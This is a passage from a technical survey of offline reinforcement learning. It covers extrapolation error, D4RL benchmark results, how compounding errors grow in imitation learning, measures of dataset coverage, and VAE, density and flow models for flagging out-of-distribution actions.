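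"Extrapolation error" is the slightly older name. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) attributes it to three causes. The data may lack the state-action pair, as with going straight on. The recorded outcomes may not reflect the true probabilities, as when ten turns happen to include no wheel slip. Or the network may fit well only the parts of the data that matter little to the new policy. Only 1% of the recorded passages are right turns, so they have little influence on a network trained by sampling the data evenly, even if the new policy always turns right.

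Online learning has the same biases but corrects them by collecting new transitions, which an offline algorithm cannot do. If the robot overrates going straight on, it goes that way, meets the locked door and records a transition with no reward. The next updates lower the Q-value. Fujimoto and colleagues note that such optimism can even be useful online, because it sends the agent to places it knows little about.

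### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect in the simulated hopper task with DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm that was then standard for continuous actions. They ran three tests. In each, one agent collected data and another learned from it without interacting with the simulator.

In the first test, the collecting agent trained for a million steps, with a lot of random noise added to its actions to give broad coverage, and the offline agent then learned from the complete record. In the second, the two agents trained side by side on the same growing record, but only the collecting agent chose actions in the simulator. In the third, the offline agent learned from a million transitions produced by a trained expert.

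The offline agent did much worse than the collecting agent in all three tests, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The side-by-side test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, yet a large performance gap appeared in every trial. Only the collecting agent's mistakes were added to the data. In the expert test, the offline agent failed to learn the task. It soon came to prefer actions that the expert never took, and the expert data contained nothing to correct its inflated value estimates for those actions.

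The problem also occurs with discrete actions, though continuous actions make it worse. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested offline learning on Atari video games, where a player chooses from a short list of joystick moves. With data from a single behaviour policy, the existing algorithms did worse than both that policy and an agent learning online. The algorithms with the best scores also had the most stable value estimates.

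Kumar and colleagues trained SAC on expert data for the half-cheetah. The resulting policies earned negative returns, while their Q-values predicted very large positive ones. Levine and colleagues report that performance first improved during training and then fell sharply. A larger dataset made little difference, as one would expect if the extra data only repeated the expert's actions. The fall resembles overfitting, in which a model memorises the quirks of a small dataset, except that overfitting normally shrinks as the dataset grows.

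The same team then compared datasets of a million transitions each from random, partly trained and near-optimal policies. TD3, another standard actor-critic algorithm, often did well on the random data but could not learn well from the near-optimal data. Kumar and colleagues explain that a random policy takes every action with equal probability, so no action is out of distribution. The three datasets also contain different states, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the actions. Still, the explanation accounts for the otherwise odd result that better behaviour in the data led to a worse policy.

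Both teams responded by restricting the actions the policy may choose. BCQ, from Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generator to propose actions similar to the recorded ones. BEAR, from Kumar and colleagues, tries to allow any action within the behaviour policy's support, however rarely that policy takes it. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a small grid world where the behaviour policy mostly leads to the bottom-right corner, but the goal is at the bottom left. Unrestricted updates spread large errors from the rarely visited squares into the well-covered ones. Evaluating only the behaviour policy prevents most of this spread, but that policy leads to the wrong corner. An intermediate restriction keeps the errors mostly in the rarely visited squares and still allows a good route.

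Their error bound has two corresponding terms. The first grows with the distance between the allowed policies and the data, and becomes infinite if an allowed policy can reach states that the data never contain. The second is the value lost when the restriction rules out the best policy. Loosening the restriction raises the first term and lowers the second. The first term is also multiplied by roughly 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so even a small error on each update can make the guarantee very weak.

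*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) still attributes the failure to inaccurate Q-values for unrecorded state-action pairs, a problem made worse by maximising over actions. It lists double Q-learning, which uses a second Q-network to reduce overestimation, among the usual ways to stabilise online learning. SAC and TD3 both use two Q-networks but still failed offline, probably because two networks trained on the same data can overrate the same unrecorded action.

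### D4RL's results in 2020

When Fu and colleagues released D4RL, they tested offline SAC alongside methods designed for fixed datasets. They also tested behavioural cloning, which ignores rewards and trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each state. The table gives normalised scores for the first version of the data, averaged over three training runs. On this scale, SAC trained online would score 100.

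| Data | Half-cheetah: SAC | Half-cheetah: cloning | Hopper: SAC | Hopper: cloning | Walker: SAC | Walker: cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.5 | 2.1 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Medium | −4.3 | 36.1 | 0.8 | 29.0 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Medium-replay | −2.4 | 38.4 | 3.5 | 11.8 | 1.9 | 11.3 |
| Medium-expert | 1.8 | 35.8 | 1.6 | 111.9 | −0.1 | 6.4 |

Offline SAC beat behavior cloning on all three random datasets and did worse on the other nine. It scored −4.3 on halfcheetah-medium, worse than choosing actions at random, although a reasonably good policy produced every trajectory in that dataset. It scored 30.5 on halfcheetah-random, where the trajectories are worse but cover more actions. This matches what Kumar and colleagues had found with TD3.

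Broader data did not always help SAC, though. Medium-replay should cover more behaviour than medium, but SAC scored close to zero on both. The replay datasets were five to ten times smaller, which may be part of the reason. In the Flow traffic tasks, SAC did better with random data than with controller data on the ring road (70.0 against 9.2), but much worse at the merge (−40.1 against 111.6). It had the highest score of any offline method in the smallest Maze2D maze (88.2), where a million transitions leave few gaps, but scored −1.9 in the largest.

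In AntMaze, offline SAC scored zero on all six datasets. The plain umaze result is good evidence of a failure in learning Q-values, because cloning scored 65 on the same data. The four medium and large datasets are harder to interpret because cloning also scored zero on them, and only conservative Q-learning scored above 10 on any of them, with results from 14.9 to 61.2. Extrapolation error is only one of several possible causes of SAC's zeros there, since successful trajectories are rare in these mazes and the value of a single reward must propagate back over hundreds of steps. Online SAC also scored zero, presumably because it never found the goal.

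Adding expert data helped less than one might expect. Half of the half-cheetah medium-expert dataset comes from an expert policy that scores about 100. Moving from medium to medium-expert data raised BCQ's score from 40.7 to 64.7 and conservative Q-learning's from 44.4 to 62.4, while cloning stayed at about 36. On the walker, the same change lowered BEAR's score from 59.1 to 40.1. The hopper was the exception, but its medium-expert file seems to have contained mostly expert data. In Adroit, most methods did about as well on the cloned datasets as on the much smaller human ones.

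Fu and colleagues count these mixtures among the behaviour policies that a learner may be unable to represent. If a simple policy network averages the two gaits, as it might average a maze controller's two directions, cloning can also produce actions outside the data, even though it uses no Q-values. Some of the weak results on mixed data may therefore come from a poor model of the behaviour policy.

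### Drift while the policy runs

Even if its Q-values are accurate at the recorded states, a policy can still go wrong at run time because its own actions can lead it to states outside the data. Suppose the robot in the recorded data always stayed within 10 centimetres of the middle of a corridor, but the trained policy steers slightly too far left and ends up 12 centimetres from the middle. The data has no examples there, so the policy's next steering command may be further off, and the one after that further still.

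*Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) reported such a shift even with conservative Q-learning, which penalizes unfamiliar actions. The log-likelihoods of the states and actions that the trained agent encountered differed clearly from those of its training data. The paper predicts a larger shift when the data come from a single policy, since an agent can easily leave a narrow distribution. Shift also occurs when the agent performs better than the policy that produced its data. Conservative Q-learning can use data from a random policy to train an agent that runs at a medium level, and a running robot passes through states that a stumbling one rarely reaches.

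The classic analysis of how such errors compound comes from imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

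J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

Here J(π) is the learned policy's expected total cost over T steps, and J(π\*) is the expert's. The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the learned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states the expert visits. The bound holds however the policy behaves in other states.

The square comes from adding up the steps that remain after a first mistake. At each step, the policy has a probability of about ε of making its first mistake. In the worst case it never finds its way back, and every later step costs 1. The expected extra cost is then about

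ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ T²ε / 2

which is within the bound. With an error rate of 0.001, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the length of a full hopper episode, it allows an extra cost of 1,000, which is the most that any policy can incur, so it guarantees nothing.

Ross and colleagues point out that some problems do show this quadratic growth. Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learned policy, asks the expert what to do in the states it reaches, adds the answers to the data and trains again. The extra loss is then at most uTε, where ε is now measured on the states the learned policy visits and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, u may be as large as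 T, which makes the bound quadratic again. DAgger cannot be used in offline learning because the policy cannot run during training.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the cloned policy's shortfall from the expert need not grow with the square of the horizon, even with fixed data. It analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gives the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic, the learner's class of policies includes the expert, and one policy serves all time steps, the upper bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the horizon, or not at all if the total possible reward stays fixed as the task gets longer. For experts that act randomly, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable.

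Most of D4RL's tasks have continuous actions, which make the classic bound useless. A learned policy will almost never exactly match an expert action of, say, 12.37 degrees, so the bound's error rate, which counts every difference as a mistake, is close to 1. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that the logarithmic-loss results do not suit such tasks either, because they require a closer match to the expert than is feasible.

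With continuous actions, the outcome depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If each step enlarges a deviation by 5%, one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if the learner may only return simple policies, errors can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the system and the expert are smooth and stable. When the system may be unstable, no method that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations can rule out exponential growth. These are worst-case results, however. When Foster and colleagues cloned an expert on the simulated walker, which has continuous actions, the shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

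Levine and colleagues treat the imitation bound as a warning for offline reinforcement learning, where the policy has no expert to copy and must depart from the data to improve on them. Limiting how far the learned policy's action probabilities differ from the behaviour policy's also limits how far the states it visits shift from those in the data, but the guarantee again involves a factor of 1/(1 − γ)² and is very loose in practice. A tight limit can also hurt performance, because if the behaviour policy is poor, every policy close to it may be poor too.

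## Measuring a dataset's coverage and its gaps

How far a policy can safely depart from the behaviour policy depends on what the dataset contains. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a dataset with two numbers, one for how good the recorded behaviour is and one for how varied it is.

Trajectory quality (TQ) is the average return of the dataset's trajectories, ḡ(D), on a scale from a random policy to an expert:

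TQ(D) = (ḡ(D) − ḡ(D_random)) / (ḡ(D_expert) − ḡ(D_random))

Trajectory quality (TQ) is D4RL's normalised score divided by 100 and applied to the data instead of a learned policy. The average score of 44 in hopper-medium corresponds to a TQ of about 0.44.

State-action coverage (SACo) compares the number of different state-action pairs in the dataset, u(D), with the number in a reference dataset of the same size from the same task:

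SACo(D) = u(D) / u(D_ref)

The table shows the results of both formulas for CartPole, a task in which a program moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns 1 point per step, up to 500. Each dataset has 100,000 transitions. The "mixed" data are 80% random and 20% expert, and the "noisy" data come from an expert that acts at random 20% of the time.

| Dataset | Average return | TQ | Different pairs | SACo |
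|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.23 | 0.00 | 55,916 | 0.59 |
| Mixed | 27.47 | 0.01 | 52,409 | 0.55 |
| Noisy | 397.03 | 0.78 | 70,710 | 0.74 |
| Replay | 208.05 | 0.39 | 95,384 | 1.00 |
| Expert | 497.48 | 0.99 | 15,496 | 0.16 |

For the expert data, TQ is (497.48 − 22.23) / (500 − 22.23) = 0.99, and SACo is 15,496 / 95,384 = 0.16. The mixed data have a TQ of 0.01, although a fifth of their transitions come from the expert. TQ averages over trajectories, and a random episode lasts about 22 steps, so the dataset contains about 3,600 random episodes and about 40 expert ones.

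The replay dataset serves as the reference because it holds everything an agent did on its way from beginner to expert, which should make it the most varied. But in one small grid world, the random dataset had 1,842 different state-action pairs and the replay dataset had 1,368, giving the random dataset a SACo of 1.35. A SACo of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the data cover the whole state-action space. Random actions don't guarantee variety either. In MountainCar, where a car must swing back and forth to get out of a valley, the random dataset's SACo was only 0.24 because the car rarely got far from its starting point.

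Counting different pairs exactly requires storing every pair seen, which takes too much memory for very large datasets. *A Dataset Perspective* instead estimates the count with an algorithm called HyperLogLog, which converts each pair into a random-looking string of bits. The same pair always produces the same string, so repeats don't affect the estimate. About one in 1,024 different pairs produces a string that starts with ten zeros, so the longest run of leading zeros gives a rough estimate of the number of different pairs. Combining many such estimates typically reduces the error to 2% or less, even for counts above a billion.

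### Which algorithms need coverage and which need quality

The study collected data in six simple environments: CartPole, MountainCar, two grid worlds and two miniature Atari games. It ran each of the five collection schemes in the table above five times per environment, which gave 150 datasets. It then trained nine algorithms on every dataset with five random seeds, for a total of 6,750 runs.

Behavioural cloning did well only when TQ was high, as expected of a method that copies its data. The deep Q-network (DQN), the standard form of Q-learning for discrete actions, and two of its variants needed high SACo. BCQ, conservative Q-learning and a third method that keeps the policy close to the data did well if either measure was high or both were moderate. Some results for two of the environments are below, as fractions of the best online policy's performance. Each SACo value is an average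 over the five datasets of that kind.

| Environment and data | SACo | DQN | Cloning | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with moving obstacles, random | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Grid world with moving obstacles, expert | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Miniature Breakout, random | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Miniature Breakout, replay | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Miniature Breakout, expert | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

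High SACo was not enough for DQN, however, which reached only 0.12 on the grid world's expert data. The moving obstacles probably produced many different states, but the expert always took the same action in any given state. SACo counts all those state-action pairs, but DQN also needs data on what happens when the agent takes other actions in those states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes this as the weakness of data from a deterministic policy. Data from a random policy have the opposite weakness, because they contain many actions but only in the states that random behaviour can reach.

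All these scores are optimistic, because they come from the best policy found during training, as judged in the simulator.

The main experiments also cover only discrete actions and, according to the paper, deterministic environments. The miniature Atari games are in fact slightly random, because they repeat the player's previous action with a probability of 0.1. SACo counts a state-action pair as covered after a single visit, which is enough to show the pair's outcome only if the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, half of the pair's possible outcomes could still be missing from the data.

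An appendix extends the analysis to D4RL's hopper, walker and half-cheetah, using the first version of the data and published scores. As before, cloning's performance closely followed TQ, and offline SAC beat a random policy only on datasets with high SACo. But here algorithms came close to the online agent's performance only when much of the data came from an expert. *A Dataset Perspective* suggests that useful behaviour in these tasks occupies only a small part of a very large space, so varied data can still contain little of it. The SACo values are also uncertain. The formula requires a reference dataset of the same size, but the replay datasets in that version had only a fifth to a tenth as many transitions as the random and medium ones, and the appendix describes no correction for this.

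### Substitutes for counting in continuous spaces

Counting distinct state-action pairs doesn't work directly in most D4RL tasks because states and actions are continuous, so almost every recorded pair is unique. A million transitions from a narrow expert and a million from a varied replay buffer would both give a count of about a million, and SACo would be close to 1 for any dataset.

The D4RL appendix deals with this by dividing each dimension into bins and counting the occupied cells. The result depends heavily on the width of the bins. The hopper has 11 state dimensions and three action dimensions, so ten bins per dimension give 10¹⁴ cells, and a million transitions can occupy at most one in 100 million of them. Nearly every transition then falls in a cell of its own, and the original problem returns. Two bins per dimension give only 16,384 cells, but each cell then groups very different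 postures together.

A cruder method is to draw a box around the data. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2021), in *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took the smallest and largest recorded value in each state dimension and divided the volume of the resulting box by that of the whole state space. They found no correlation between this ratio and exploration or performance. One reason may be that a box can be mostly empty. If a robot's recorded positions lie in two opposite corners of a building, the box covers the whole floor. The ratio also shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions grows. If the data span half the range of each of the half-cheetah's 17 state dimensions, the box fills less than 0.001% of the space.

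Entropy also takes account of how evenly the data are spread, which a count ignores. For the junction with 990 left turns and 10 right turns, the number of different actions is 2. The entropy is

−0.99 · ln 0.99 − 0.01 · ln 0.01 = 0.056

and e^0.056 is about 1.06, so the record is hardly more varied than one with a single action. When *A Dataset Perspective* replaced SACo with entropy, the algorithms' results looked much the same, but most datasets had values close to 1 and were hard to tell apart. Random data also scored much higher than before, probably because a random policy visits the few states it can reach fairly evenly. Estimating entropy in a continuous space still requires bins or a model of the density.

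The entropy of the behaviour policy's actions is easier to estimate, but it doesn't measure which states the data cover. A robot that moves at random takes varied actions but may never get through a narrow doorway, in which case its data cover only one room.

Another approach is to measure the distance from a state-action pair to its nearest recorded neighbours. This needs no bins, and unlike a single score for the whole dataset, it shows where the gaps are. The result depends on how one weighs a degree of steering against a metre of position, so changing the units can change which records count as near. One can also convert the distance into a local density, since ten records within a small radius mean denser data than ten within a large one. But the hopper's state-action pairs have 14 dimensions, so halving the radius multiplies the estimated density by 2¹⁴, or 16,384, and small errors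 in distance become large errors in density. The density models that some detectors use have a similar problem.

Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, compared three of these measures on job-shop scheduling, the problem of assigning manufacturing steps to machines so that all the work finishes as early as possible. They generated data with simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm, both combined, and random choices. The three measures were SACo, TQ and the average distance from a near-optimal schedule's transitions to the ten nearest recorded ones, with distances computed on a neural network's internal representation of the transitions. Only SACo correlated significantly with their offline algorithm's performance, with a rank correlation of −0.946 with the excess time of the resulting schedules. Dataset size may explain part of this correlation.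 The random dataset had 100 trajectories per problem and the reference dataset had 16, so the random dataset's SACo of 7.7 partly reflects its larger number of records.

Swazinna and colleagues wanted to help companies decide which of their existing datasets are worth the cost of offline learning, and they proposed two indicators that need no map of the state space. The estimated relative return improvement (ERI) is

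ERI = (best return − average return) / average return

The ERI of hopper-medium is roughly 1.3, since its best episode has a return of 3,222 and its average return is about 1,412. The estimated action stochasticity (EAS) measures how much the recorded actions vary. To compute it, one trains a neural network to predict a normal distribution over actions in each state, then averages the predicted standard deviations over the dataset. A combined indicator ranks the datasets by ERI and EAS and gives the ERI rank twice the weight.

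They compared these rankings with how much published algorithms had improved on each dataset's average return. On 12 D4RL datasets for the running robots, the rank correlation was 0.59 for ERI, 0.39 for EAS and 0.85 for the combination. On 16 datasets from a simulated industrial plant, it was 0.91 for ERI, 0.13 for EAS and 0.75 for the combination. EAS did poorly there because of datasets whose controller was so bad that adding random actions improved it. Without those datasets, its correlation was 0.83.

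These correlations probably overstate how well the indicators work. Both ERI and the improvement it is meant to predict are divided by the dataset's average return, so a low average raises both. The indicators also failed to distinguish some very different cases. All three random datasets were generated the same way, but the best algorithm's improvement was almost 16 times the original average for the half-cheetah, about 4.5 times for the walker and close to zero for the hopper.

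### Coverage relative to a policy

None of these measures except the distance to a near-optimal schedule depends on where the learned policy will go. A dataset can cover 99% of a building and still be useless to a robot whose only route to the dock runs through the remaining 1%. Theoretical work therefore uses the concentrability coefficient, which compares the data with a particular policy. In its simplest form, it is the largest ratio between the policy's occupancy and the data's:

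C(π) = max over (s, a) of ρ_π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where μ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the data. Suppose that a new policy spends 20% of its time in the right-hand corridor, compared with 1% in the data, and behaves there as the recorded robot did. The ratio for the corridor is 0.20 / 0.01 = 20. If the data contain nothing from the corridor, it is 0.20 / 0, which counts as infinite.

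The ratio limits how much errors can grow when the policy moves away from the data. Suppose the learned Q-values have an average squared error of 0.01 over the dataset. In the worst case, all of that error is in the corridor, which holds 1% of the data, so the average squared error there is 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. The new policy spends 20% of its time in the corridor, so its average squared error is 0.2, which is 20 times the error measured on the data. If the ratio is infinite, the error on the data puts no limit on the error under the new policy.

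Taking the maximum makes this measure very strict. A policy that spends a thousandth of a percent of its time in a region with no data also has an infinite coefficient, though that region may hardly affect its return. Some versions average the squared ratios over the data instead. In the corridor example, if the policy spends the remaining 80% of its time where the other 99% of the data lie, the square root of that average is only about 2.2. The average is still infinite if the policy visits a region with no data.

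Full coverage means the coefficient is finite for every possible policy, including one that drives into the corridor and stays there. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, use this to argue for evenly spread data. If a building has 100 equally large sections and each supplies 1% of the data, no policy can have a ratio above 100 for any section. Any other division leaves some section with less than 1%, and a policy that stays in that section has a ratio above 100 there. But Santos and colleagues point out that the coefficient is hard to use for planning data collection, because calculating it requires knowing the environment well enough to tell everywhere any policy could go.

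Single-policy coverage, also called partial coverage, requires a finite coefficient only for one good policy, usually the optimal one. Expert data easily satisfy this because the ratio between the expert's occupancy and the data distribution is about 1, yet offline SAC still fails on such data. Algorithms generally need some form of pessimism to benefit from partial coverage, assuming the worst about parts of the space that the data do not cover.

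Whether partial coverage is enough depends on what else the learner can assume. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) settles an open question by proving that partial coverage and two common assumptions are not enough to make learning possible from a reasonable amount of data. The first assumption is that the learner's set of candidate Q-functions includes the optimal one. The second is that applying a Bellman update to any candidate gives a function that is also available to the learner.

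In a simplified version of the counterexample, a robot chooses between two doors. One gives a slightly higher average reward and leads to a random room in group B, while the other leads to a random room in group A. From group B, the robot reaches a hall where the recorded action earns a reward of 1. From group A, it reaches a different hall, where a reward of 1 requires one of two actions that never appear in the data. Both doors appear equally often in the data, so the coefficient for the best policy is at most 2. Yet every room has the same optimal value, so even knowing those values exactly doesn't show which door leads to the hall where the recorded action earns the reward.

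The learner can find out by detecting the difference in reward, Δ, which takes about 1/Δ² samples. If it has only separate transitions, its other option is to find a room that appears at the end of one recorded step and the start of another, which takes about √N samples for N rooms. With a reward difference of 0.01 and a million rooms, the two methods take about 10,000 and 1,000 samples. Shrinking the difference and adding rooms raises both numbers without limit, while the coverage stays the same. A version of the result also holds for complete trajectories, as in D4RL.

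Liu, Snyder and Wei also give three conditions that make learning possible. The first is a clear gap in value between the best and next-best actions. The second is a penalty for departing from a reference policy. For this case they reduce the data requirement from the order of 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall, so halving the shortfall takes four times as much data instead of 16. The third suits continuous actions, where a gap is unrealistic because actions very close to the best one are usually almost as good. Each can be combined with any of three conditions for estimating Q-values accurately, and seven of the nine combinations are new. The paper also gives the first analysis of conservative Q-learning for problems too large to store a separate value for every state and action.

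These results can't be run as a test on a D4RL file, because the occupancy of the best policy is unknown before training and the conditions on Q-values concern functions that the learner has not yet found.

### Broad data or good data

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) directly tested the trade-off between coverage and quality. They collected data with expert policies for the Adroit pen task and for a version of the large AntMaze where the robot can be sent to any goal. They added different amounts of noise to the experts' actions, which made the datasets more varied but less expert. They also varied the amount of data available for learning Q-values and for learning the policy, and ran each combination with eight random seeds. The noisier datasets generally gave better policies. Park and colleagues recommend prioritizing coverage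 over quality when collecting data, especially around the states that a good policy is likely to visit.

They attribute this to what happens at run time. In a separate experiment on six D4RL tasks (two AntMaze, one kitchen and three Adroit), they trained policies offline with implicit Q-learning, a method that avoids evaluating unrecorded actions, and then continued training online. Throughout, they measured the squared difference between the policy's actions and those of a near-optimal policy on three sets of states:

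- states in the 95% of trajectories used for training
- states in the 5% held back for validation
- states that the policy itself reached when it ran

In many of the tasks, online training reduced the policy's error only on the states it reached itself, not on the training or validation states. The error on the states it reached was also the best predictor of its performance. Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can for the states in the data, and often fail because the policy generalises poorly to other states. A detector that checks only for unfamiliar actions, the usual focus, could therefore miss an important source of failure.

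The states a policy visits change as it improves, which complicates this interpretation. A robot that stops bumping into walls no longer visits the difficult states next to them, so its average error can fall even if its actions in those states are no better. Park and colleagues also note that the error can be misleading when several actions are equally good. If the near-optimal policy passes an obstacle on the left, passing it safely on the right counts as a large error.

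Another experiment supports their explanation without involving Q-values. They trained two policies to imitate the same AntMaze data, one using the robot's ordinary x and y coordinates and the other using each coordinate converted into 32 smooth functions of position. Both versions contain the same information, and the two policies had nearly the same error on training and validation states. But the policy using the converted coordinates had much lower error on the states it reached on its own, and it performed much better. How well a dataset covers a new state therefore depends partly on how the learner represents that state.

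The benefit of broad data also depends on the algorithm. Park and colleagues compared ways of turning learned Q-values into a policy in 15,488 runs. One method copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high values. Another adjusts the policy towards higher Q-values while keeping it near the data. On a walking task with data from an agent that explored without a goal, the first method scored 99 and the second 191, using Q-values learned the same way. The first makes less use of varied data because its policy can't move beyond the range of recorded actions.

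The later scheduling experiments by van Remmerden and colleagues partly support the preference for coverage. Their algorithm produced its best schedules when it learned from random data. These were on average 10.7% longer than the best known schedules, compared with 13.1% when it learned from the genetic algorithm's much better schedules. They attribute this to each step's reward measuring exactly how much the schedule has lengthened, and to every schedule having the same number of steps, so that a random policy completes as many steps as an expert.

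To check this, they removed these features from the problem. When episodes had a 10% chance of ending at each step, random data became the worst of the four sources, producing schedules 39.1% longer than the best known, compared with 27.4% for the dispatching rules. When the whole reward came at the end, schedules were 13.7% longer than the best known with random data and 12.9% longer with the genetic algorithm's data, a difference within the variation between runs.

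On D4RL's running robots, offline SAC learned much more from random data for the half-cheetah than for the hopper and walker. The half-cheetah's episodes continue even when it moves badly, while the hopper and walker fall early, which leaves few later states in their data. The robots differ in other ways too, but the result fits Park and colleagues' advice to seek coverage near the states that a good policy visits. In AntMaze, random movement would probably add little useful coverage, since the robot would rarely get far from its starting point.

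## Flagging unfamiliar states and actions with models of the data

Coverage measures describe a whole dataset, but an offline algorithm has to evaluate individual actions in individual states. It can do this by training a model on the recorded states and actions, without the rewards, and measuring how poorly a proposed action fits the model. The measure may be the error in reconstructing the action, its probability density, or its distance from the recorded actions.

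### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder converts an input into a list of numbers called the latent code, and the decoder learns to rebuild the input from it. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds random noise to the code during training and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. Decoding a random code drawn from that distribution then produces a new example that resembles the data. In a conditional VAE for offline learning, both networks also receive the state, and the decoder outputs an action.

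BCQ's action generator is a conditional VAE. For each recorded state and action, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in the code. Fujimoto and colleagues draw a code z from this distribution and train both networks to minimise

‖a − D(s, z)‖² + λ · KL

where D is the decoder and

KL = −½ · Σⱼ (1 + ln σⱼ² − μⱼ² − σⱼ²)

The KL term is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1, in which case the code carries no information about the action. A code number with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 carries much more information and adds about 3.8 to the term.

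BCQ chooses an action without using the encoder. It draws 10 codes from the standard normal distribution, clips every number in them to between −0.5 and 0.5, and decodes them into 10 candidate actions. Clipping changes about 62% of the numbers and keeps the decoder away from unusual codes. Another network adjusts each candidate by at most Φ, and BCQ takes the adjusted candidate with the highest Q-value.

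BCQ has no OOD score or threshold, but its limit Φ works much like a threshold by setting how far the policy may move from the generated actions. BCQ amounts to behavioural cloning when Φ is zero and there is a single candidate, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning when Φ is very large and there are many candidates. When Fujimoto and colleagues raised Φ on expert data, performance fell and the Q-values became less stable.

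The same kind of model can also give an explicit score if one keeps the encoder. This score is the reconstruction error ‖a − D(s, z)‖, where z is now the code for the proposed action a. A percentile of the errors on the training data can serve as the threshold. *Beyond Penalization* uses this score as a baseline for its own detector.

The reconstruction error can be low for actions missing from the data and high for recorded ones. Suppose steering commands run from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and the recorded robot turned at −0.8 half the time and at 0.8 the other half. If the code carries too little information to tell the turns apart, the decoder minimises its squared error by always returning the average, 0. Going straight, which the robot never did, then has an error of 0, while both recorded turns have an error of 0.8. *Beyond Penalization* attributes the VAE's poor detection on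 D4RL's running robots to this kind of smoothing.

If the code carries too much information, the networks can copy any action, and the reconstruction error is small even for unfamiliar ones. BCQ's code has twice as many numbers as the action, so only the noise and the KL term limit copying. BCQ itself avoids this problem because it never encodes a proposed action.

### Probability density

A more direct approach is to estimate π_β(a | s), the behaviour policy's density at the proposed action. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a conditional VAE. Their method, SPOT, defines support by a density threshold ε. A VAE's exact density is too hard to compute, so SPOT uses a lower bound on its logarithm:

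ln π_β(a | s) ≈ E[ln p(a | s, z)] − KL

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the action accurately, and the second subtracts a penalty that grows as the code carries more information about the action. The negative of this estimate works as an OOD score. Averaging over several codes makes the bound tighter, but SPOT's policies for the running robots performed about equally well with one, five or ten codes, so Wu and colleagues use one.

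In theory, SPOT requires the log-density of the policy's action to exceed ln ε in every state. In practice, it uses only the average over the recorded states, which can hide serious violations. For example, if ln ε is −2, a policy whose actions have a log-density of 0 in 90% of states and −10 in the other 10% passes because its average is −1.

SPOT then replaces even this average limit with a penalty and trains the policy to maximise

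Q(s, π(s)) + λ · ln π_β(π(s) | s)

A larger λ keeps the policy closer to common recorded actions. Wu and colleagues try up to six values of λ per dataset, run the resulting policies in the simulator and keep the best value. They then train 10 new policies with that value to get the published score. How unfamiliar SPOT's actions can be therefore depends on simulator results, which they list as a limitation.

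SPOT's scores also depend on the choice of density model. When Wu and colleagues replaced the VAE with a single normal distribution, the score on medium-expert data fell from 86.9 to 77.7 for the half-cheetah and from 99.3 to 79.9 for the hopper. A single normal distribution cannot represent two separate gaits, which would explain the drop on these mixtures. On hopper-medium, which comes from one policy, the simpler model scored higher, at 96.6 against 86.0.

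*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that VAE density estimates still contain considerable errors, and it uses a diffusion model instead. Accuracy is especially important for this method because its penalty jumps from 0 to λ when the estimated density falls below a threshold ε. If ε is 0.01, an estimate of 0.011 gives no penalty, but 0.009 gives the full penalty. The same difference changes SPOT's penalty by only λ · ln(0.011/0.009), or about 0.2λ.

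Another option is a flow model, which converts an action into a noise value z = f(a, s) through steps that it can reverse exactly. Its log-density is

ln π_β(a | s) = ln p(z) + ln |det ∂f/∂a|

where p is the density of the noise and the last term corrects for stretching and squeezing. *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a flow model because this density is exact, whereas a VAE gives only a bound. But it is exact only for the fitted model. In regions without data, the fitted density can still be far from the behaviour policy's.

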